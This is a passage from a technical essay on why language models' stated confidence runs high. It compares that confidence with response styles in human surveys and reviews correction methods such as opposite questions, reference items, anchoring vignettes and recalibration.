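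Many of those 50s may express uncertainty about the chances rather than a probability of 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) examined why suspiciously many people answered 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they found that this excess disappeared when people chose from explicit response options instead of naming any number. They concluded that some people had used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea. A follow-up question can separate the two meanings. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

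A similar reading may fit some models. If the base Llama-3.1-8B in the study by Proskurina and colleagues mostly wrote numbers near 50, it may have meant no more by them than a person means by "fifty-fifty". A tuned model's 95 could also be a stock phrase, but one expressing confidence.

### Separating trait from bias in 56 models

The most thorough test of response styles in models comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures five traits with 300 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the statements are reverse-keyed. They gave each model every statement in a new chat, at temperature zero.

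Their measurement model describes the answer of respondent $i$ to statement $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for forward statements and −1 for reversed ones.

Take a respondent with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5, on a scale with midpoint 3. The average answer is 4.5 to forward statements and 2.5 to reversed ones. The trait pushes the two averages apart, while the bias raises both. Half their difference therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

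$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{F}_i - \bar{R}_i), \qquad \hat{b}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{F}_i + \bar{R}_i) - m$$

In the example, these formulas recover 4 and 0.5. They give a neutral trait of 3 and a bias of 1 for a respondent who answers 4 to everything. Five of the 56 models answered all 300 statements with a single number.

The same logic works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. With enough statements for the noise to average out,

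$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of trait and bias across respondents. The right-hand formula gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. The correlations for people and models have opposite signs on every trait:

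| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| Models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. For neuroticism, the figures are 9% and 84%. Leaving out the five models that always gave the same answer lowered the models' correlations only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.74.

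These shares measure how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias, not how biased any one model is. If all 56 models had identical personalities, even a tiny bias would account for 100% of the variation. The best models, which were proprietary, were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among open models, bias fell only weakly with model size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

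Meyer and colleagues also looked at 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. Psychologists usually take it as a good sign when a respondent's answers to different items of a scale agree. In the models, this agreement depended almost entirely on how many items were reverse-keyed, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −0.41 in people. The models had looked consistent because their bias pushed every answer in the same direction. The average correlation between items was 0.61 where all or nearly all were forward-keyed, and close to zero where forward- and reverse-keyed items were balanced.

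Ordinary confidence requests are all forward-keyed, so a higher number always means that the answer is more likely to be right. With $k = +1$ throughout, a model's average reply is $\theta + b$, and more questions of the same kind cannot separate $\theta$ from $b$. A model that states similar confidence from one prompt to the next may have a stable estimate of its accuracy or only a stable bias.

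### Does the direction of the bias clear post-training?

Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training explains the bias. Training a model to please its users might make it agree too readily, but that should push all models the same way, and the models they tested were biased in both directions. They argue that training models to give socially desirable answers would show up in the trait estimates, by making models look more agreeable and less neurotic.

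The argument rules out one strong, shared push towards agreement, but not different effects in different models. In Ansari's random-number experiments, tuning led different models to favour different numbers. The point about social desirability is also weaker than it looks, because an equally strong effect in every model would change the average trait without adding variation between models. Every model in the study had been post-trained, and Meyer and colleagues recommend testing base models next.

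Unlike response styles in questionnaires, stated confidence is too high in nearly all tuned models. A shared effect of tuning would produce this pattern, but it could equally come from a habit the models share because they learned from similar text.

### Agreement in yes/no questions

Two 2025 studies tested whether models tend to say "yes". Braun gave five models nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish and varied the wording of each question. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

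In English, replacing the two options with a plain yes/no question made the models choose the second option, now expressed as "no", 31% to 203% more often. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The comparison for the "disagree" version is faulty, because "no" there stands for the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" replies with how often the model had chosen the second. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so consistent answers would have meant 2,915 "no" replies, but it gave 1,390.

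The "agree" and "disagree" versions form an opposite pair, so the logic of the acquiescence index applies to them. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two, or 50% of the time overall. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions give:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
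| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", the opposite of Braun's conclusion. All five do in Polish, and two do in German. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, the lean could come partly from treating "disagree" as "agree", since they mostly answered "yes" to both versions. That can't explain the results for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, which answered "yes" to the "disagree" version about twice as often as to the "agree" version.

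The increase in second-option answers is real, but it has another possible cause. The neutral version always listed the options in the same order, so the models may have favoured whichever came first.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found the opposite lean, toward "no", in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including two that Braun also tested, to judge news headlines while playing people with given profiles. The models said "yes" 23% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive and 41% of the time when asked whether it was negative, or 32% overall. Some headlines may have been neither, in which case answering "no" to both questions would be reasonable.

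The same team found that the models' support for 210 statements about values depended on the response format. The models supported 74.5% of the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, where any answer above the midpoint counted as support, but 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. A study of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern in people, who were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a yes/no format than on a scale.

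These results fit the two-sided biases in the personality study better than they fit a general tendency to agree. A model's tendency to answer "yes" seems to depend on the task and the wording, so it would poorly explain confidence that is high nearly everywhere.

### Models avoid the ends of survey scales

The equation from Meyer and colleagues has no term for extreme or midpoint responding, so a respondent who answers 5 to every forward statement and 1 to every reversed one gets a very high trait score and no bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, provides evidence on those two styles. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items about their performance, engagement and change at work. The audit covered 47 ordinary language models, each playing the same 100 employees from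 short profiles that included age, education and position.

| Respondents | Answers at the ends | Answers at the midpoint | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 21% | 1.00 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 33% | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | under 1% | 45% | 0.39 |
| Median of the 47 models | 3% | 38% | 0.54 |

The last column gives the typical standard deviation of a model's answers to one item, relative to that of people's answers. All the models' answers varied less than people's, and those of newer models tended to vary slightly less still. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that post-training may favour moderate answers but did not test this. If they are right, post-training moves survey answers towards the middle of the scale, whereas preference tuning moved confidence ratings towards the top in the experiments by Leng and colleagues.

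Much of the moderation may come from having the model answer as a stranger. An employee's age and job reveal very little about their opinions, so an answer near the middle is a safe guess. A statistical model fitted to the same profiles predicted people's answers only 1% better than other respondents' overall answer frequencies did.

On the acquiescence index, the median model was only 0.21 human standard deviations above people because two larger differences mostly cancelled out. The typical model agreed less than people did with forward statements (by 1.2 standard deviations) and more with reversed ones (by 1.4). This drift towards the middle is not visible in the index alone.

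The audit also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86 out of 5 on "I usually resist new ideas", compared with 1.86 for people. It seems to have answered most negative statements as if they were positive.

Such misreading could distort the personality results too. A respondent with trait $\theta$ who misses the reversal gives an average answer of $\theta$ to both kinds of statement. The formulas then give a trait of $m$ and a bias of $\theta - m$, so the whole trait is counted as bias. Meyer and colleagues partly tested for this by removing reversed statements that contained explicit negation, which changed the correlations by at most 0.08. That test would not detect a model that does not treat "I keep my cool" as the opposite of worrying.

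### No single style fits both tasks

Stated confidence can be compared with questionnaire ratings by converting it to a five-point scale, where anything above 87.5% becomes a 5. Cacioli's seven small models stated 95% or more in 92% of their replies, which would all become 5s. In the audit, the median model chose either end of the scale only 3% of the time.

The surveys did not produce many end-of-scale answers, and few confidence ratings fell near 50, so a general preference for extremes or for the middle does not explain the results. When asked for a random number, tuned models avoided both the endpoints and round numbers. The tendency to answer 95 therefore seems specific to requests for confidence, or perhaps to ratings of the model's own work more generally. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found is some evidence for the second possibility.

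The comparison is limited because these results come from different studies, mostly of different models, and the survey models were answering as other people. A cleaner test would have one model, answering as itself, rate both its own answers and a varied set of survey statements on the same scale.

### Where the analogy holds

Stated confidence, like a response style in a questionnaire, can be systematic without reflecting what the question asks about. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, stated about the same average confidence on three tests of differing difficulty, much as an acquiescent person gives similar answers to quite different statements.

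Language models also round their stated confidence, as questionnaire respondents do. Rounding can explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence falls on certain numbers, but not why those numbers are so high. When Gemini stated 100% on MMLU, it was right only 83% of the time. Under the rules of Manski and Molinari, a 100 stands for 97.5 to 100 from someone who uses multiples of five, and for 95 to 100 from someone who uses only multiples of ten. An average success rate of 83% would fit only someone who never uses anything but 0, 50 and 100, and Gemini used other values as well.

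### Where it breaks down

It is less clear who counts as a respondent in a study of language models than in a survey of people. Meyer and colleagues count each model as one respondent, but several of their 56 models are different sizes of the same family, and many probably learned from overlapping text. The models are therefore less independent than 56 strangers would be, and the statistical uncertainty is larger than the sample size suggests. A single model can also play 100 different employees, so it is unclear whether it should count as one respondent or many. In people, a response style is supposed to be a lasting trait, but the models' bias was stable within a questionnaire and less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

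The scales also differ in meaning. A questionnaire item such as "I worry about things" has no correct answer, so researchers need opposite statements to detect a bias. Stated confidence can be checked against how often the answers are right, so an extreme rating is not a fault in itself. The middle of the confidence scale is not neutral either, since on a question with four options, 50% is twice the success rate of random guessing.

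People also have reasons to round that a model lacks. Manski and Molinari suggest that people round to keep communication simple or to signal that they know the answer only roughly. Ulmer and colleagues add that unnecessary precision can seem pedantic, and that a round number commits the speaker to less. Survey researchers also treat rounding as a sign of how much thought a respondent gives to a question. *Video in Survey Interviews* lists it under "thoughtful responding" and reports that more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in a web survey. A model saves no effort by writing 95 instead of 93. It may have picked up the habit from text by people who did have such reasons, in which case its round numbers look like theirs but don't convey the same thing.

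Manski and Molinari recommend that interviewers ask people how much they rounded and why. A model would answer these questions by generating more text, and its explanation for a stated confidence of 95 could be as unreliable as that number.

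## Using opposite questions and known probabilities to measure scale use

As in questionnaires, a reverse-keyed question can help distinguish a model that overrates its answers from one that favours high numbers. The researcher asks how likely an answer is to be right and, in a separate conversation, how likely the same answer is to be wrong. The conversations have to be separate because a model that sees its first reply can subtract that number from 1.

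Suppose the model replies 0.90 to a question and 0.30 to its opposite. The two chances should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.20. If the model adds the same amount $a$ to every estimate, its replies for an estimate $p$ are $p + a$ and $(1-p) + a$, which sum to $1 + 2a$. So $a$ is 0.10 and the corrected estimate is 0.80. Averaging the first reply with 1 minus the second gives the same result, (0.90 + 0.70)/2. Meyer and colleagues applied this method to forward- and reverse-keyed statements.

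If a model writes 0.95 both for the probability that an answer is right and for the probability that it is wrong, the two sum to 1.90. A model that writes 0.95 for "right" and 0.05 for "wrong" gives a sum of 1. It may still be badly overconfident, but its replies depend on which question it is given.

Someone who bought two opposite bets at the first model's prices would certainly lose money. At 0.90 and 0.30, the bets would cost 1.20 together, and only one can win, paying 1. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured a model's incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit about tenfold, so much of the incoherence they measured was not a fixed habit of scale use.

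### What a pair cannot show

A constant shift is only one way to distort an estimate. A model might also compress its estimates or exaggerate them, which a straight line can represent:

$$c = a + b\,p$$

With $b$ below 1 the replies are closer together than the estimates, and with $b$ above 1 they are further apart. The two replies now sum to

$$(a + bp) + (a + b(1-p)) = 2a + b$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Replies of 0.90 and 0.30 fit all of these cases, among others:

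| Shift $a$ | Slope $b$ | Estimate $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| −0.15 | 1.5 | 0.70 |

The corrected estimate of 0.80 is therefore right only if the slope $b$ is 1. In general, the averaging method gives $0.5 + b(p - 0.5)$, so it does not remove compression or exaggeration around 0.5.

If $2a + b = 1$, the pair shows no sign of distortion. With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, an estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.70 and the opposite estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.30, so the two still sum to 1. Any other scale use, linear or not, also goes undetected if it treats the two halves of the scale as mirror images. For example, a model that wrote 0.95 for every estimate above one half and 0.05 for every estimate below it would pass this check.

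### Adding a third option

Questions with more than two options provide the missing equation. If exactly one of $K$ options is right and the model rates each in a separate conversation, the replies should sum to $Ka + b$. Subtracting the sum for a pair from the sum for three options therefore leaves $a$. In the compressed example, the replies sum to 1.00 for the pair and 1.25 for the three options, so $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$. This works only if the same line applies to both kinds of question.

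Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used relations of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The models wrote probabilities between 0 and 1 for single and combined events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One relation was

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

If replies follow a straight line, the left side equals $a$, because two shifts are added and one is subtracted. Relations with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms should stay at zero, and those with two more added than subtracted terms should equal $2a$. The models' replies broadly followed this pattern, as people's do, with smaller deviations in larger models.

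Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a person judges an event with true subjective probability $\theta$ by drawing $N$ mental samples and combining them with a prior centred on 0.5, whose strength is $\beta$. The average judgement is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.82. A pair of opposite questions would not reveal this compression, because the shift and slope satisfy $2a + b = 1$.

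The pattern is weaker evidence for compression than it looks, because it requires only that $a$ is positive. An upward shift would produce it, and so would writing 0.5 every time, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. Their study also can't show what tuning contributed, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were preference-tuned and the LLaMA models probably were too. The LLaMA models took system messages, which are a feature of the chat versions.

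### The sums of 1.14 and 0.71

In a more recent test, Li, He and Li (2026, *Beyond Calibration*) used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For instance, a statement may follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

Li and colleagues tested two systems, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. Jev is a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe describes its training only as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, so it's unclear whether it included preference tuning. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model that they ran in its chat format, so it had been through some tuning, though they don't describe which kind. They read its probabilities both from the first token of a yes/no answer and from numbers it wrote.

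| System and type of number | Average sum, label and its negation | Average distance of that sum from 1 | Average sum, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, built-in probability | 1.05 | 0.064 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, first-token probability | 0.74 | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, written number | 1.05 | 0.122 | 1.03 |

The sums of 1.14 and 0.71 therefore do not come from written numbers. The 1.03 in the last row is three times the average written reply for a single label, which was 0.009 above one third. The same model's probabilities were too low when Li and colleagues read them from its tokens and slightly too high when it wrote them as numbers.

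The sums for pairs and triples together determine the line's shift and slope. For Jev, the shift is 0.09 and the slope is 0.88, a mild compression. But when Li and colleagues worded the negation as "either X or Y", naming the other two labels, the pairs summed to 1.00, which changes the shift to 0.14 and the slope to 0.73. A straight line also implies the same pair sum at every level of confidence, but Jev's pairs summed to about 1.13 where Jev was least certain and 1.01 where it was most certain.

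Qwen's written numbers fit a single fixed line even less well. The solution has a slope of 1.26 (exaggeration) on the items about texts and statements, but 0.87 (compression) on the remaining items, about medical research questions. This is partly because Qwen's replies cluster. It wrote only eight distinct values, and 70% of its replies were 0.95 or 0.05. When replies jump between two values, the fitted slope depends heavily on how many estimates fall on each side of the jump.

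Qwen's frequent answers of 0.05 are also evidence that it has no general habit of writing high numbers. Its two answers summed to within 0.1 of 1 in 88% of pairs, but in 47 of the 480 pairs it gave more than 0.5 to both a label and its negation. Its average is therefore too high largely because of these occasional contradictions, and subtracting 0.03 from every reply would make most of the consistent pairs worse.

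Passing such a test means little by itself. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their checks by giving one third to each label and two thirds to each negation for every item. They also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite events summed to almost exactly 1, but this result doesn't show how well calibrated the model's stated confidence is.

### When both sides seem likely

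In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) examined only the probabilities that models wrote out. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B as agents in a simulation of how opinions spread. Each agent saw a claim, its own previous probability and its neighbours' probabilities, then wrote a new probability. For the opposite question, Imel and Qi reversed the claim and replaced every probability $p$ in the prompt with $1 - p$.

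Qwen's shift was not constant. On 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, its pairs summed to 1.18 on average, which would imply a shift of 0.09 per answer. When the prompt also contained the original source text, the pairs summed to 0.89. On real fact-checking claims, they summed to 1.35 for true claims and 1.02 for false ones, a difference that a fixed habit of scale use should not produce.

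The negations of real claims were sometimes imperfect, so Imel and Qi also built 24 small cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The inconsistency was two to ten times larger than the change from an ordinary paraphrase. When Qwen saw a record of the outcome, 215 of its 288 pairs summed to exactly 1, but the full set missed 1 by an average of 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have missed by about 0.67 on average. Errors that large look more like a failure to apply the evidence to one of the two claims than like generous use of the scale.

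Imel and Qi corrected the replies by averaging each with 1 minus the reply to the opposite question. For a fixed pair whose sum differs from 1 by $\delta$, this lowers the average Brier score of the two replies by exactly $\delta^2/4$. For replies of 0.90 and 0.30, the reduction is 0.01. The averaged reply can still score worse than the better of the two original replies. After five rounds of simulation, averaging beat the better wording for only one of the three models.

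These studies asked about events, labels and claims, but none asked a model whether its own answer was right or wrong, the question on which saturation is strongest. They suggest that researchers should publish the full distribution of pair sums, because an average of 1.18 could come from a small shift in every pair or a large contradiction in a few, and only the small shift reflects scale use.

### Items with known probabilities

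A more direct way to find $a$ and $b$ is to ask about events with known probabilities, using dice, urns or stated base rates. Two urns are enough in principle. Suppose 10% of the balls are red in one urn and 90% in the other, and the model gives 0.30 and 0.90 as the chances of drawing a red ball. The slope is (0.90 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75 and the shift is 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225. If the model then writes 0.90 as its confidence in its own answer, its estimate is also 0.90, as in the first row of the earlier table. If it had instead given 0.20 and 1.00 for the urns, the slope would be 1 and the shift 0.10, so a stated confidence of 0.90 would correspond to an estimate of 0.80.

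For two reference items with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and replies $c_1$ and $c_2$, the estimate behind another reply $c$ is

$$\hat{p} = p_1 + (p_2 - p_1)\,\frac{c - c_1}{c_2 - c_1}$$

More items would reduce the noise and show whether the line is straight. The corrected figure is the model's estimate, which may be wrong. If that figure is 0.80 and such answers are right 60% of the time, scale use does not explain the remaining 20-point gap. Recalibration, which fits replies directly to accuracy, would correct both errors without separating them.

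All this assumes that the model uses the scale for urns as it does for its own answers, but there are good reasons to doubt that. A prompt that mentions 30 red balls out of 100 practically contains the reply "0.30", so the model can copy or calculate it without using a confidence scale. It would then appear to have no shift and a slope of 1, even if it wrote 0.95 after nearly every trivia answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ownership bias, which also suggests that models rate their own answers more generously.

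The method fails if replies do not vary. When $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.95, the formula divides by zero, and no correction can recover different estimates that the model reports as the same number. When they are close but not equal, small changes in wording can greatly alter the result.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) comes close to this design. It gives models Bayesian reasoning problems, each with a correct probability that can be compared with the model's answer. But it treats confidence reports as a different kind of measurement and does not use the problems to correct them.

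### Anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

Survey researchers face the same problem when people from different countries rate their own lives. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

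The respondents also rated several invented people, described in *anchoring vignettes*, on the same scale. The most powerless was Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Since everyone rated the same description of Moses, differences in his ratings reveal differences in scale use. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues placed each respondent relative to the vignettes, the order of the countries reversed.

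The simplest version of this correction only records whether a self-rating is below, equal to or above each vignette, so it doesn't assume that ratings follow a straight line. King and colleagues also show that if they do, two vignettes determine the line, by the same algebra as the two urns. Both versions assume *response consistency*, which means that people use the scale for themselves as they do for the vignettes, and *vignette equivalence*, which means that everyone sees the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error.

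Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, extended the idea to a scale from 0 to 100. Their *calibration questions* include vignettes but also simple pictures, such as a grey circle whose darkness people rate. They describe each person's rating as

$$r = a + b\,w$$

where $w$ is the average rating that everyone would give to the same thing. Among 3,358 online workers, a typical shift was about 8 points in either direction, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.4 and 1.6. About three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another.

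That last figure modestly supports using reference items, but it comes from people, and two fifths did not carry over. The differences also varied in size along the scale, and groups that agreed on items rated around 70 often disagreed on items rated around 55. For a language model, results from urns in the middle of the range may therefore be a poor guide to scale use between 90 and 100, where most stated confidence falls.

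Benjamin and colleagues avoided pictures with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded. Urns and dice have the same flaw. Other models' answers to the same kind of question, with success rates known from repeated trials, would be a closer match. But the model rating those answers might misjudge them, so its ratings would reflect both its errors and its scale use. Surveys involve a similar tradeoff. Average ratings of well-being correlated more strongly with ratings of vignettes (0.39) than of pictures (0.12), possibly because people used the scale more similarly for well-being and vignettes, or because they imagined the vignettes with details from their own lives.

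Calibration questions without known answers have another limitation. Benjamin and colleagues measure everyone against the average respondent, so the average shift is zero by definition. Applied to 50 tuned models, their method could identify those that give higher numbers than the rest. It could not detect a habit that all 50 share, which is what tuning is mainly suspected of causing. Detecting a shared habit would require comparing the models' answers with known probabilities or with a base model's answers to the same items.

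No published study seems to have used anchoring vignettes or calibration questions to correct the confidence that language models state. The closest studies concern other kinds of ratings. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) converts written survey answers into ratings by comparing their text with that of anchor statements. These anchors define points on the scale, and the model does not rate them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reported that models rated political figures more favourably in Arabic and Chinese than in other languages, and it did not assume that ratings were comparable across respondents.

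### Thresholds instead of a line

A straight line is a poor description of a model that gives most of its replies as 90, 95 or 100. *Threshold models* treat replies as ordered categories. The respondent has a continuous estimate $e$, perceives it with some random error $\varepsilon$, and gives reply $k$ if

$$\tau_{k-1} < e + \varepsilon \le \tau_k$$

The thresholds $\tau$ are the points at which the reply changes. In King and colleagues' example, if "elderly" starts at 40 in one country and much later in another, the same word describes people of very different ages. Raising every estimate has the same effect as lowering every threshold, so high estimates and low thresholds are hard to separate without vignettes. Vignettes help because their levels are the same for everyone.

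A researcher could also reduce the copying problem by asking for the chance of a red ball on a scale from 1 to 5, so that the model can't repeat a percentage from the prompt. The researcher could then vary the share of red balls in small steps to find where the reply changes. Suppose it changes from 4 to 5 at 70%. If the same threshold applies when the model rates its own answers, a 5 means only that it estimates a chance above 70% that the answer is correct. An ordinary conversion of the five points to percentages would treat that 5 as 100%.

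Researchers could give these urn questions to an SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model trained from it to see whether the threshold for a 5 fell after preference tuning. They could then test whether the same threshold applies when the models rate their own answers by using it to predict how those ratings change on a different scale. If a model's threshold for the top rating on urn questions is 70% on one scale and 90% on another, and it uses the scales consistently, it should give its own answers fewer top ratings on the second scale.

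## What recalibration can and cannot repair

Researchers use urns and vignettes to try to measure a model's scale use directly, whereas recalibration relies on how accurate the model's past answers were. A researcher takes one set of questions, finds how often the answers at each stated confidence were right, and fits a map from stated confidence to accuracy. The researcher then uses the map to replace the model's stated confidences on a second set of questions. If answers at 95% confidence were right 80% of the time, every 95% in the second set becomes 80%.

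Recalibration is easy to do and also helps locate the source of error. Any error it removes on the second set came from the numbers the model used to state its confidence. The rest may remain because the model ranks its answers badly, because it gives the same number to answers that deserve different ones, or because the outcomes are hard to predict.

### Fitting the map

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants. It works on log-odds, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and turns the result back into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

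$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

The map pushes confidence away from 50% when $a$ is above 1 and towards 50% when $a$ is below 1. The constant $b$ shifts all the log-odds up or down. Logistic regression on right and wrong answers finds the best $a$ and $b$.

A confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so any Platt map with positive $a$ leaves it at 100%. To apply Platt scaling to a saturated model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote 100 after most of its answers, a researcher would first have to replace 100 with a value such as 99 or 99.9, and that arbitrary choice would affect the fit.

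*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing map from stated confidence to accuracy with the smallest squared error, without assuming a particular curve. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring confidence values and assigns them their combined accuracy. It can handle a stated confidence of 100%, but it needs more data than methods that assume a curve because it overfits more easily.

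The 100 invented answers used earlier to explain the scores show the difference. The model got 48 of 60 answers right when it stated 95% confidence, 29 of 30 at 90%, and 4 of 10 at 70%.

| Map | 95 becomes | 90 becomes | 70 becomes | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.145 | 0.54 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.63 |
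| Each value's own accuracy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.73 |

These scores overstate how well the maps work because the maps are fitted and scored on the same answers. The score in the last row, for example, depends on answers with a stated confidence of 90 being correct more often than answers at 95, a difference that could be luck.

Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because a strictly increasing map preserves the order of every pair of answers, including ties, and AUROC depends only on that order. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, so it can map different confidences to the same value. It merged 90 and 95, which raised AUROC by turning 348 pairs in the wrong order and 48 in the right order into ties. On new questions, the same merger could hide a real difference between the two levels.

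A recalibration map takes only the stated confidence as input, so it must assign the same value to all 60 answers at 95. The last row therefore has the lowest Brier score that any map could reach on this set. GPT-4 is the extreme case on GSM8K, where it always states 100. Recalibration would change each 100 to about 94, which would be almost perfectly calibrated on similar questions but would still not show which answers were wrong.

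### Did tuning only relabel the scale?

Suppose a model has the same estimate $e$ of its chance of being right before and after tuning, but states a confidence of $f_0(e)$ before and $f_1(e)$ after. If both functions are strictly increasing, recalibration undoes both. The two checkpoints' recalibrated confidences should then match on every answer, apart from sampling error, and their AUROCs should match even without recalibration. Both checkpoints must rate the same answers, since otherwise a change in accuracy could look like a change in confidence.

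A mismatch would rule out simple relabelling, but it would not show that the model's estimates had changed. For example, if the tuned model writes 95 for every estimate above 0.6, its scores will fall because it gives different estimates the same number, even if the estimates have not changed.

Matching scores before and after tuning don't show that a model's confidence still carries the same information. Suppose a model answers 100 history and 100 geography questions and gets 60 right in each subject. Before tuning, it states 90% confidence in its right history answers, 50% in its wrong ones, and 70% in every geography answer. After tuning, the subjects are swapped. The two checkpoints have the same accuracy, Brier score and AUROC, and these still match after both are recalibrated. Yet the model's confidence no longer distinguishes right from wrong answers in history, and now does so in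 geography. Comparing the checkpoints answer by answer would reveal this change.

Even agreement on every answer would not show whether tuning had changed the model's estimates or only the confidence it states, because recalibration maps stated confidence to the same accuracy in either case. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as items with known probabilities.

None of the three comparisons of stated confidence before and after tuning included this test, but the figures from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Correcting the average error in each bin lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. Their tuned Llama 3.1 70B has an ECE of 0.414 in its chat format, so recalibration on the same ratings would lower its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.079 or less. That is far below 0.1875, the score of a model that always gives 25% for each of the four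 options. For Gemma 3 4B, the same calculation guarantees only a score of 0.187 or less, which is practically no better than always giving 25%.

### One temperature for a tuned model

The best-known evidence that a simple map can undo the effect of tuning concerns token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the probabilities $p_i$ of an RLHF model's answer options with a temperature $T$:

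$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

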